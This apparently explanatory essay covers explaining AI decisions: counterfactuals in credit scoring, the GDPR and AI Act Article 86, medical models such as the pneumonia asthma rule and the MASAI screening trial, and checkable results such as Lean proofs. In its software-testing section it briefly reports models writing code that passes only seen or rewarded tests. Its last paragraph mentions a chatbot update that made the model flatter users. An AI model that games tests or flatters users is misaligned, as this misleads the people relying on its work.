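Suppose a company calculates a credit score like this:

score = half of yearly income in thousands of euros + 10 × years at current address − 30 × missed payments

The company accepts anyone who scores at least 50. An applicant with an income of €60,000, two years at her address and one missed payment scores 30 + 20 − 30 = 20, so the company refuses her. Without the missed payment, she would score 50, so the company can tell her that it would have accepted her if her record had shown no missed payment.

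The company can discover this without looking inside the model, by entering her data again without the missed payment and comparing the two results. The same test would work on a neural network with billions of parameters, because it only compares outputs. Researchers did much the same when they removed a hint from a question to see whether a chatbot's answer changed. The explanation is faithful in a limited way, because it correctly identifies a fact that made a difference but leaves out the steps by which the system used that fact.

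Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed this kind of explanation for the GDPR in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2018). One attraction is that a company can give reasons without publishing its formula. With a very simple score, though, a few counterfactuals may give the formula away. Here are four changes that would each have been enough:

| Change to the application | New score |
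|---|---|
| No missed payment | 30 + 20 − 0 = 50 |
| Five years at the address | 30 + 50 − 30 = 50 |
| Income of €120,000 | 60 + 20 − 30 = 50 |
| Income of €80,000 and four years at the address | 40 + 40 − 30 = 50 |

If the applicant knew that the score was a weighted sum and that each change only just reached the threshold, she could use school algebra to work out the relative weights from the first three rows. A system with hundreds of inputs would be much harder to reconstruct this way.

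### How a true counterfactual can mislead

All four rows are true, so someone must choose which one to give the applicant. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell suggest looking for the smallest change. To compare years with euros, they divide each change by how much that fact typically varies from person to person.

Suppose missed payments typically vary by 1, incomes by €20,000 and time at an address by two years. Removing the missed payment then has a size of 1, and staying three more years at the address has a size of 1.5. The company would mention the missed payment because it is the smallest of the three changes. But if time at an address typically varies by five years, the extra three years have a size of 0.6, and the company would tell her that she had moved too recently. Her score and the refusal are the same in both cases. A company could also choose the explanation least likely to cause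 a complaint.

An explanation may cite things the applicant can't change, such as a missed payment or her age, but it can still help her contest the decision. If she did pay the bill, she can have the record corrected, and if a different age would have changed the result, she may have grounds to complain of discrimination.

Counterfactuals also assume that everything else stays the same. Suppose the applicant finds a job in another city that pays €80,000. She gains 10 points for her higher income but loses the 20 points for her old address, so her score falls from 20 to 10. The company may also have changed its formula by the time she applies again. The explanation only describes what the system would have done with different data on the day she applied, though she might reasonably take it as a promise.

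The most serious problem is that a counterfactual can correctly explain a bad model. Suppose people with one missed payment are as reliable as everyone else, and the 30-point penalty comes from faulty training data. The explanation would still be true, because the company would have accepted her without the missed payment. To discover the fault, someone would have to compare how reliably many customers paid, which a customer with one explanation cannot do.

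### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so it may not help when an employee reads a score and then decides. Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risks, closes part of this gap. It covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems, so it can apply even when a human is involved.

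The relevant systems are those listed in Annex III of the Act, except those used in critical infrastructure. According to the law firm Cooley, the list includes systems for employment, education, law enforcement, credit and insurance. Under *Article 86*, as published online by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a person can ask for an explanation if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they think it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

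The organisation that uses the system owes this explanation. If Article 86 applied to a case like CK's, she would ask the phone operator, which might know little about a score it had bought from another company. The operator would need to get the reasons from its supplier first.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC takes this to mean that the GDPR comes first where both could apply. BEUC also argues that the CJEU's reading of "meaningful information" should guide Article 86. It wants companies to explain important decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons if they think they owe no explanation. It quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who argues that the content of an explanation should depend on the right it supports.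 Someone with a right to correct their data needs to see the errors in it, while someone with a right against discrimination needs to know which factors the company used.

### Did the postponement include Article 86?

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, the date given in *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry. But in July 2026 the EU postponed most duties for the high-risk systems in Annex III to 2 December 2027, mainly because the technical standards that companies needed were late.

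Formally, the right to an explanation in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* keeps 2 August 2026 as the starting date for every provision without a date of its own, and it sets no separate date for Article 86.

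It is less clear whether anyone can use this right yet. Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in Section 1 of Chapter III and so does not apply to the systems listed in Annex III until December 2027. A company could argue that no system is legally high-risk until then, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to. A customer could reply that Article 86 refers to the systems in Annex III, which anyone can already look up. Both readings are possible, and the amendment doesn't settle which is correct.

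Article 111 may leave a longer-lasting gap. If a high-risk system is on the market before the postponed date, the Act covers its providers and users only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this would let a private lender use an older credit score indefinitely without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

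For a customer like CK, the GDPR is therefore the safer basis for a request, though it may also change. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, reports that in August 2026 the European Parliament was still considering a separate proposal to amend it.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

For decades, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the federal rules that implement it, a lender that refuses an application must state the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Stating only that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough. The official commentary adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to be helpful.

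The commentary also describes ways to find the main reasons for a score. One is to compare the applicant with people who only just passed. Suppose those people averaged 35 points for income, 25 for time at their address and −5 for missed payments in the invented system above. The refused applicant had 30, 20 and −30, so she fell short by 5 points on each of the first two and by 25 on missed payments, which the lender should list first. This method produces one ranking, whereas the counterfactual method produced four possible explanations, but the ranking again depends on the comparison group.

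American notices can be very brief. A lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short, so she has to guess what would have helped. But the lender must list the real reasons, even when it isn't obvious how they relate to creditworthiness. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said there is no exception for models too complex to explain. The bureau withdrew dozens of other guidance documents and policies in 2025. The duty to give reasons is more secure than such guidance because it comes from the Act, which only Congress can repeal.

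### Is there a moral right to an explanation?

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people have a moral claim to explanations because explanations help them look after their own interests. Employers, lenders and public offices make decisions that people cannot easily avoid. To deal with these institutions, people need to know the rules in advance so they can adapt to them, and they need to be able to object when someone applies the rules wrongly. Vredenburgh calls this informed self-advocacy. An institution that withholds the information people need to do this leaves them at its mercy, even when it means well.

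Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, makes a related argument about autonomy, the ability to shape one's life according to one's own goals. Vaassen imagines a system called GOV-1 that selects applicants for all government jobs more reliably than any other method. Even if the system is fair, applicants who don't know what it looks for can't sensibly decide what to study or which experience to seek. They don't know which changes in their application would change the result, and a counterfactual explanation would give them this information.

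On this view, an explanation after a refusal may come too late, because people need to know in advance what counts so they can plan their lives around it. The GDPR partly meets this need. When they collect people's data, companies that make automated decisions must also provide information about the logic involved, even if nobody asks for it.

Some philosophers doubt that AI systems should have to explain more than people do. Vaassen discusses Zerilli and colleagues (2019), who point out that human decision-makers and bureaucracies can be just as mysterious. But a hiring committee can tell a candidate that her references were unconvincing without explaining what happened in its members' brains. Vaassen wants only this kind of reason from a machine, a demand modest enough to apply to people too.

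A stronger objection is that accuracy, audits and appeals protect people better than explanations do. Few people benefit from a right they have to claim for themselves. With nH Predict, the American nursing-care program, fewer than one in five hundred patients reportedly appealed, although most appeals succeeded. At that rate, if a credit system wrongly refused 500 people, at most one would appeal. Reducing wrongful refusals by a fifth would spare 100 people without requiring any of them to read an explanation. An audit can also reveal a pattern of discrimination that no single refused customer could see. In medicine, some researchers likewise argue that proven reliability is enough without an explanation.

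Credit is a difficult case for this objection because lenders cannot fully measure their own mistakes. A phone company finds out whether the customers it accepts pay their bills, but it rarely learns whether those it refused would have paid. A system can therefore look accurate while wrongly refusing many people. Audits can partly correct for this, for example by accepting some borderline applicants and checking whether they pay, but they won't necessarily find a stranger's debt in one customer's file. That customer may be the only person who could recognise the mistake, and to do so she needs to be told what counted against her.

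Appeals depend on explanations for the same reason. CK had a right to contest the refusal, but without knowing its basis she could only insist that she could afford €10 a month. A short list of the data used and the facts that mattered most would have given her something to dispute, and an employee with the power to overrule the score could have compared her good rating with the refusal. If she only wanted a working phone, though, the operator could have offered her a prepaid contract or asked for a €30 deposit to cover the first three months, without having to explain the score.

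## Medical AI: models that can be read and models that have been tested

Hospital records show how patients fared with the treatment they received, but not how they would have fared without it. In the 1990s, this gap caused errors in models that American researchers had trained to predict which pneumonia patients could safely stay at home. The researchers noticed the problem because one of the models was simple enough to read. By contrast, a large Swedish trial measured how an AI system affected breast screening without anyone having to explain how the system worked. The two cases seem to support opposite conclusions about whether doctors should use models that nobody can explain.

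### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts an effort to predict pneumonia patients' risk of dying, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. The researchers were also testing a less accurate program that produced simple if-then rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients.

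Doctors consider asthma a serious risk in pneumonia. But *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account of the project, reports that the doctors the researchers consulted thought the rule probably described a real pattern in the records. Patients with asthma usually went straight into intensive care, and this care worked so well that fewer of them died.

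A true pattern can lead to a dangerous prediction. Suppose 20 in 100 pneumonia patients with asthma would die at home but only 5 in 100 die in intensive care, while 11 in 100 pneumonia patients without asthma die.

1. Hospitals give asthma patients intensive care, so the records show a death rate of 5 per cent for them and 11 per cent for everyone else.
2. A model trained on these records learns that asthma lowers the risk.
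3. A hospital uses the model to decide whom to admit, and sends asthma patients home because their predicted risk is low.
4. Without intensive care, 20 per cent of them die.

Testing the model on held-out records would not have revealed the problem, because the patients in those records came from the same hospitals, where people with asthma also received intensive care. The model would have predicted a death rate of 5 per cent for patients with asthma, and the test records would have matched. A safer model that predicted 20 per cent would have done worse on the test.

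In *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem*, Sullivan (2022) traces the error to an assumption in the original research, that patients who were very unlikely to die in hospital would also be very unlikely to die at home. More records of hospital patients could not have disproved this assumption.

The team decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They could have fixed the asthma problem, for example by removing asthma from the data, but nobody could tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received extra care, the networks might recommend sending them home too. The team chose logistic regression instead, a simpler method that gives each fact about a patient a weight and adds up the results. It had learned the same asthma pattern, but they could correct it by changing one number.

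As Sullivan points out, the researchers only inferred that the networks had learned the asthma rule. They could have checked by entering the same patient with and without asthma, much as a lender can re-enter an application without the missed payment. But this test only finds problems that someone thinks to test for. The records contained 46 facts about each patient, which make 1,035 pairs, and a neural network can combine many more than two facts at once.

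### A readable model can also be accurate

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the pneumonia datasets, with 14,199 patients, and trained a more flexible kind of readable model. It has a graph for each fact, such as age, showing how much each value raises or lowers the risk, and a few charts for pairs of facts. To make a prediction, it adds the patient's number from each graph and chart to a starting value and converts the total into a probability.

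Suppose the starting value is −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of about 10 per cent. An 86-year-old patient with a very high fever gets 0.35 for age and 1 for the fever, roughly as in the real model. If asthma contributes −0.3 (an invented figure), the total is −1.15 and the predicted risk is 24 per cent. Doctors who distrust the asthma graph can change this contribution. Setting it to zero raises the predicted risk to 30 per cent, and setting it to +0.3 raises it to 37 per cent.

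Caruana and colleagues compared models by their AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing would score 0.5. They also tested the models on a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days:

| Model | Readable? | AUC for pneumonia deaths | AUC for readmissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
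| Random forest (many decision trees) | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (combines many simple models) | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The new readable model did best on pneumonia and nearly tied for first on readmissions. The table leaves out the neural networks of the 1990s, but they had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data, so the readable model was roughly as good as they were.

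*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that such results are common when the data consist of meaningful facts like age and blood pressure. Rudin calls it a myth that people must always give up accuracy to get a readable model. Readability can improve accuracy, because people who understand a model can find mistakes in the data. When Rudin helped predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the results of different methods varied by at most 1 per cent on the same data, while correcting the data brought much larger gains.

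Even a readable model can be too large to check in full. The readmission model had 4,456 graphs and charts, and checking them all at a minute each would take about 74 hours. Doctors can instead look at the few that matter most for a particular patient, but then they may never see an error that affects other patients.

A readable model also shows a pattern without showing its cause. The new pneumonia model predicted lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care, but they could not be sure without investigating further. Whether such a pattern needs correcting also depends on how people use the model. Caruana (2022), in the slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the original model good for health insurers, who want to know how patients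 fare with the care they usually get. It needs repair only when doctors use it to decide on that care.

### The Swedish breast-screening trial

Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 to breast screening, and two radiologists normally read each woman's X-rays. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could take over part of this work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported reading.

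The software, Transpara, is a neural network that gives each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious places on the images.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that, in the first results, AI-supported screening found 29 per cent more cancers and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent. But a screening method can find more cancers and still miss dangerous ones. The researchers therefore followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which tend to be more aggressive and which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due.

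Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection rates in the first row come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper:

| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
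| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers designed the trial to show that AI-supported reading was not much worse than standard reading, and decided in advance to tolerate up to 20 per cent more interval cancers. The rate with AI-supported reading was 12 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. AI-supported reading passed narrowly, because the upper end of that interval was just below the 20 per cent limit. Lund University's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", is true of the totals (82 compared with 93), but chance could easily explain a difference of 11.

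AI-supported reading was also more sensitive, finding 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers therefore probably would not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have been found at the next screening. Others might never have harmed the woman, and finding those leads to unnecessary treatment. The expert panel thinks the extra cancers suggest a real benefit, because most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Comparing deaths and the results of later screening rounds would give stronger evidence.

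None of these results required an explanation of Transpara's scores. Because the researchers assigned women to the reading methods at random, they could attribute differences between the groups to the method. They could also see what happened when radiologists acted on the scores, which the pneumonia records could not show. If some radiologists trusted the software too much, the results already include any harm this caused.

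### Do doctors need to know why something works?

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has often lacked a theory of why its treatments work, and should not hold AI to a higher standard. Buijsman (2026) summarises the argument in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*. London thinks choosing an explainable system over a more accurate one can harm patients, because doctors will miss more diseases or order more unnecessary tests. Similarly, Shah told Stanford HAI that doctors routinely prescribe some 4,900 drugs without fully knowing how most of them work, and rely on randomised trials that show they help.

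MASAI supports this argument well, because Transpara went through the same kind of trial as a new drug. The pneumonia networks had passed only a test on old records, so their failure doesn't count against London's view. It does show that "accurate" can mean two things, since the networks accurately predicted who would die under existing care, but the hospitals needed to know who would die without it.

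The comparison with drugs has a weakness, however. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) points out that aspirin works the same way year after year, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. People also decide how an algorithm works, so a developer can often choose a readable model, whereas a drug company can't simplify aspirin's natural mechanism.

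Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, ask what would justify a doctor in believing an opaque system's result. Their answer is that the result comes from a process that is usually right. They list four kinds of evidence for this:

- Developers have compared the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- The results hold up when the developers vary the model's assumptions.
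- Similar systems have a good record in practice.
- Experts in the field have judged the system sound.

Transpara does well on this list. The pneumonia networks would have passed at least part of the first test, since their predictions matched the held-out records. Medical experts could have stopped the networks from being used, but they spotted the asthma problem only because it was visible in a different model. Durán and Jongsma accept that insight into a system's workings adds to the evidence of its reliability. In one passage they even call this insight necessary. Véliz and colleagues note that this is hard to reconcile with Durán and Jongsma's claim that reliability doesn't require it.

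A doctor can be justified in believing a system's output and still not know what to do. Durán and Jongsma imagine a system that correctly warns of a raised risk of blood infection in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics at once to be safe, while another waits for symptoms, also to be safe, because antibiotics have side effects. Neither an explanation of the system nor proof of its reliability would settle which doctor is right.

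### Readable models and added explanations

Rudin opposes explaining a black box by adding a second, simpler model that imitates it and supplies reasons, though Rudin's proposal is often confused with a demand that developers explain their black boxes. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong about the original in one case in ten, and users can't tell which cases those are. Even when the two models agree, they may use different facts.

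Saliency maps can mislead in a similar way. They highlight the parts of an image that most affected a network's answer, but they don't show how the network used those parts. Rudin shows two such maps for a photograph of a dog, one meant to explain why it might be a Siberian husky and the other why it might be a flute, and they look almost the same.

Ghassemi and colleagues also warned in 2021 that current methods cannot reliably explain an AI system's result for an individual patient, and may give doctors false confidence. They concluded that hospitals should rely on thorough testing, whereas Rudin concludes that hospitals should use readable models. A hospital could reasonably insist on both where a good readable model exists.

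The marks in MASAI, like a saliency map, show only a place on the image. They were useful because a radiologist could examine that place and judge whether it looked like cancer. A doctor given a pneumonia patient's predicted risk has nothing comparable to examine.

MASAI compared the software with a second radiologist, not with a readable model, so it doesn't refute Rudin. But it shows what hospitals could lose by refusing opaque systems until an equally good readable one exists. Savulescu, Babic and Cohen think readable models are worth building where possible, but hard to build for images and text. Rudin replies that even image models can include some readable parts without losing accuracy.

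*Against Interpretability* (Krishnan, 2020) questions the goal of interpretability, arguing that people want to understand a model for some further purpose, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination, and can often achieve that purpose more directly. For instance, they can look for discrimination by comparing outcomes across groups. This is a useful challenge to anyone who demands explanations without saying what they are for. In the pneumonia study, though, comparing predicted and actual deaths among asthma patients would have found nothing wrong. Reading the model revealed an error that nobody had thought to look for, and such errors are hard to find by direct testing.

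### What a trial can miss

A trial might have missed the asthma error too. Suppose 500 of every 10,000 pneumonia patients have asthma, with the death rates from the earlier example, and that the model's advice lowers the death rate among everyone else from 11 to 10 per cent:

| Patients | Deaths with usual care | Deaths with the model's advice |
|---|---|---|
| 500 with asthma | 25 | 100 |
| 9,500 others | 1,045 | 950 |
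| All 10,000 | 1,070 | 1,050 |

Overall, the model saves 20 lives, but deaths among asthma patients quadruple. Researchers would see this increase if they analysed asthma patients separately, but only after 75 more of them had died. If the researchers had read the model first, they could have found the problem without these extra deaths.

Even a separate analysis may not help for smaller groups. Gommers and colleagues found that the gain in sensitivity was consistent across ages and levels of breast density. But a condition that affects 1 per cent of women would have affected about 530 in each half of the trial, and the average rate would be expected to produce fewer than one interval cancer among them. The trial could not have detected even a doubling of that rate.

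A system can also become less reliable when its surroundings change. Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that correctly learns to suspect serious cancer in people who live near a toxic factory. If the factory closes, the algorithm may keep recommending surgery that people in the area no longer need. Such overtreatment is hard to notice, because a patient who stays well after an unnecessary operation looks like a success. Véliz and colleagues think only a randomised trial can expose it, so one trial at the start may not be enough.

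The model may also change, and an update can leave doctors relying on habits they formed with the old version. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared it with version 2.1 on Norwegian data. The older version gave the top score to 87.1 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5 per cent. The two versions gave the top score to almost the same share of interval cancers (45.0 and 44.5 per cent). The newer version looks better, but the scores determine which women get a second radiologist, so the trial's results do not automatically apply to the newer version.

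### What patients, doctors and regulators need

Even when a system has good average results, a hospital may still owe each patient an explanation. Buijsman cites Chan's (2023) argument that doctors must be able to explain a diagnosis or recommended treatment to respect a patient's dignity and autonomy. An opaque system may also hide a choice that the patient should make. Véliz and colleagues describe a system that recommends chemotherapy. If it ranks treatments by how long people survive, it may be a poor fit for a patient who cares more about avoiding pain, and neither she nor her doctor can tell this from the recommendation.

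Durán and Jongsma reply that the problem in such cases is the lack of choice, not the system's opacity. A system could list several suitable treatments with their risks, and the doctor could discuss them with the patient without explaining the algorithm. That would meet most of patients' needs, provided the developers also disclose what the ranking is meant to maximise.

If a clinic calls a woman back after screening, she can have further tests, and her doctor can use the results to explain the diagnosis. It is harder to give an explanation to a woman who gets a normal result and later develops cancer. The clinic can tell her that only one radiologist read her images because the software gave them a low score, and that this method did well in a trial. But it probably can't tell her why the score was low.

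Doctors mainly need to know when to overrule a system, and current explanations seem to help them with this as little as they help other users. Buijsman cites several studies in which explanations brought little or no improvement, including one by Nagendran and colleagues (2023) on prescribing decisions. Buijsman adds that participants also got no better at predicting the systems' behaviour, so the explanations probably failed to make the systems understandable, and better explanations might still help.

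Some explanations can put doctors off a useful system. Shah describes a model that predicted deaths in hospital partly from visits by a priest. Doctors might dismiss this as absurd, since a priest's visit doesn't cause death. But a doctor whose next step is to call the family only needs to know that nine of the last ten such predictions were right.

Buijsman proposes using opaque systems for a different task. One experimental system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best tell them apart. It leaves the final diagnosis to the doctor, who can then explain it using the test results. This task would have suited the pneumonia networks better than deciding whom to send home, although a system that suggests the wrong tests can still do harm.

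Regulators have to judge a system before it reaches thousands of patients, so they need more than an explanation of individual results. They could ask doctors to check a readable model, like the pneumonia one, for patterns that existing treatment might have caused. For software like Transpara, they could require a randomised trial of radiologists working with it, and approve only the version and use that the trial covered. Before an update, the developer could run both versions on the same stored images, as the Norwegian comparison did. Clinics would then have to keep counting interval cancers, because a test on stored images cannot show how radiologists will respond to the new scores.

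## Computer-checked proofs and other results that users can verify

A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, even if nobody can explain the system that found it, whereas doctors usually have to act on a predicted risk before they can find out whether it was right. On 6 November 2026, the American company Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced that its research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a problem about quantum computers that had been open since 2008. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the system had a complete proof on the third day of its run, and the proof checker Lean accepted it.

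### What the theorem says

A quantum computer can factor large numbers far faster than an ordinary computer can with any known method, because the problem contains a hidden repeating pattern. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis asked whether such large speed-ups are also possible on random data, which almost never contain such a pattern.

Speed here is measured by how many times a computer has to look at its input, a long string of 0s and 1s. An ordinary computer reads one bit per look, while a quantum computer's look can cover many positions at once. Earlier researchers had shown that if a quantum computer answers a yes-or-no question after T looks, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the input bits of degree at most 2T. Such a polynomial is a sum of terms that each multiply together at most 2T bits. An ordinary computer can imitate the quantum computer if it can estimate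 this sum from a few bits.

PSI gives an example with four bits:

f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

The influence of a bit is the change in f when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all 16 possible strings. It is 0.25 for bit 4, 0.02 for bits 1 and 2, and 0.01 for bit 3, so an ordinary computer should read bit 4 first. If bit 4 is 0, f lies between 0.1 and 0.4 and averages 0.2. If bit 4 is 1, f lies between 0.6 and 0.9 and averages 0.7. The computer can therefore estimate f to within 0.2 after reading only bit 4.

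This strategy would fail if f could vary widely while each of a billion bits had only a tiny influence. The theorem rules this out by guaranteeing that, however long the string is, some bit has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, where v is the variance of f and d is its degree. An ordinary computer can keep reading influential bits until f hardly varies any more. For nearly all strings, the number of bits it must read grows at most like a fixed power of T.

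People can misread a theorem even after Lean has confirmed it. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos responded to the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture by telling 137,000 followers on X that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead". Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, replies that the proof rules out only one kind of speed-up, which he and Ambainis had already conjectured did not exist. The theorem does not affect the factoring of large numbers, where the input has a pattern.

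### How a proof checker works

To use Lean, a person or an AI system writes both the theorem and its proof in a formal language. Lean then checks that every step follows from a definition, an axiom or an earlier result. A proof that the sum of two even numbers is even might go like this:

1. Since a and b are even, a = 2m and b = 2n for some whole numbers m and n.
2. Therefore a + b = 2m + 2n.
3. This equals 2(m + n).
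4. Since m + n is a whole number, a + b is even.

If step 3 contained 2(m × n) instead, Lean would reject the proof. A tired referee might miss that error on page 80 of a long paper.

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. *Provably Safe AI*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, compares checking to confirming that something is a needle once somebody has found it in the haystack, and says a program that checks proofs can be 300 lines of Python. The part of Lean that does the final check is longer, but experts can still examine it, and other programmers have written separate checkers to compare it with.

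The checker's result depends only on the text of the proof, so it would be the same if a student had written the proof or a program had produced it by chance. Users can know that the proof is correct without knowing how Anthropic trained its model or what the model's activations were.

When Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a proof of the same conjecture in 2019, mathematicians had less evidence that it was correct. Aaronson welcomed their 19-page paper in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* before studying it carefully, and the paper later turned out to contain a mistake. He had not yet understood the 2026 proof either when he wrote about it, but he believed it because Lean had accepted it and other experts had understood it.

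### What people still have to check

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant. A small difference can turn a famous problem into an easy exercise. Mathematicians have long known that at least one bit must have an influence of at least 4v/n, where n is the length of the string, which is close to zero for a string of a billion bits. If the formal conjecture had let the guaranteed influence shrink as the string got longer, Lean would have correctly accepted this old result as a proof, but the question about quantum computers would still have been open.

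People also have to make sure that Lean checked the proof at all. In a discussion in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), an experienced user looked at a project on P versus NP, another famous open problem, and found that the main file was empty, so Lean had checked nothing. A proof can also contain placeholders for missing steps, or assume as an axiom the statement it was supposed to prove. Lean can list the assumptions behind a theorem, but a person has to check them.

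Reading a theorem's statement and the definitions behind it is far less work than reading the proof. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Someone who read one line per second without a break would need 201 days to finish. The statement and its definitions take up a tiny part of those lines.

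### Tests, translations and films

Most checks are less complete than Lean's. Suppose a chatbot writes a program that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year. The program could pass 199 tests, one for each year from 1901 to 2099, and still be wrong about 2100. Testing every input is rarely possible. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a computer running a billion tests per second would need 585 years to try them all.

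When a check is incomplete, it also matters how the system produced the answer. If a model has seen the tests, or its training rewarded it for passing them, it may write code that handles those cases and fails on others. Passing is then weaker evidence that the code is correct. For important programs, developers can ask for a formal proof that the code meets a specification for every input, but they still have to get the specification right.

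A bilingual reader can check a translation fairly thoroughly by comparing it, sentence by sentence, with the original. But the person who asked for the translation often can't do this and has to pay someone else. The only complete way to check a film suggestion is to watch the film.

Whether a check is worth the trouble depends on what it costs and how much loss it prevents. On average, it prevents a loss of

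chance of a serious mistake × share of mistakes the check catches × cost of a mistake

Here are four examples with invented figures:

| Output and check | Chance of a mistake | Share caught | Cost of a mistake | Average loss prevented | Cost of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday card, bilingual reader | 5% | 90% | €10 | €0.45 | €40 |
| Contract, bilingual reader | 5% | 90% | €20,000 | €900 | €200 |
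| Payroll program, tests | 10% | 80% | €10,000 | €800 | €200 |
| Suggested film, reading reviews | 30% | 50% | €5 | €0.75 | €3 |

It makes sense to check the contract and the payroll program, but not the card or the film. An explanation can be worth having if it makes a check easier or more thorough, as a route drawn through a maze does. But weighing the effort of a check against the harm from a mistake is misleading when they fall on different people. For example, an insurer that counts only its own costs will check too few of the claims it refuses.

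Even a worthwhile check may leave too much risk. After the tests, the payroll program still has an expected loss of €200, because they miss one mistake in five. A company can probably accept that, but a hospital would not accept tests that miss the same share of mistakes in software that sets radiation doses.

### Which systems need no explanation?

Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim argued in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) that not every learned system needs to be interpretable. They exempt systems whose mistakes have no significant consequences, and systems for problems studied and tested well enough in real use that people trust the results. Their examples are programs that choose advertisements, sort post by postal code or help aircraft avoid collisions. In their view, people need explanations when they can't fully specify what they want from a system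 and so can't test for it. By contrast, the formal statement of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture specifies exactly what counts as success.

Low stakes are a good reason not to demand an explanation of a film suggestion, but many low-stakes results can matter a lot together. In *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Muhammad Ali and colleagues placed job advertisements on Facebook with identical targeting. In the most extreme cases, Facebook showed timber industry jobs to an audience that was 90 per cent male and supermarket cashier jobs to one that was 85 per cent female. Steering a whole sex away from a line of work matters, even if missing one advertisement hardly does. The researchers found the skew by comparing audiences, without asking for an explanation of each advertisement.

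A good track record can also be misleading. The pneumonia networks did well on old patient records despite the asthma problem. Doshi-Velez and Kim's exemption would not have covered them, because it requires testing in real use. But even a track record from real use may stop being relevant when the system or its surroundings change. ChatGPT, for example, had been in use for years when OpenAI released the update that made it flatter users.

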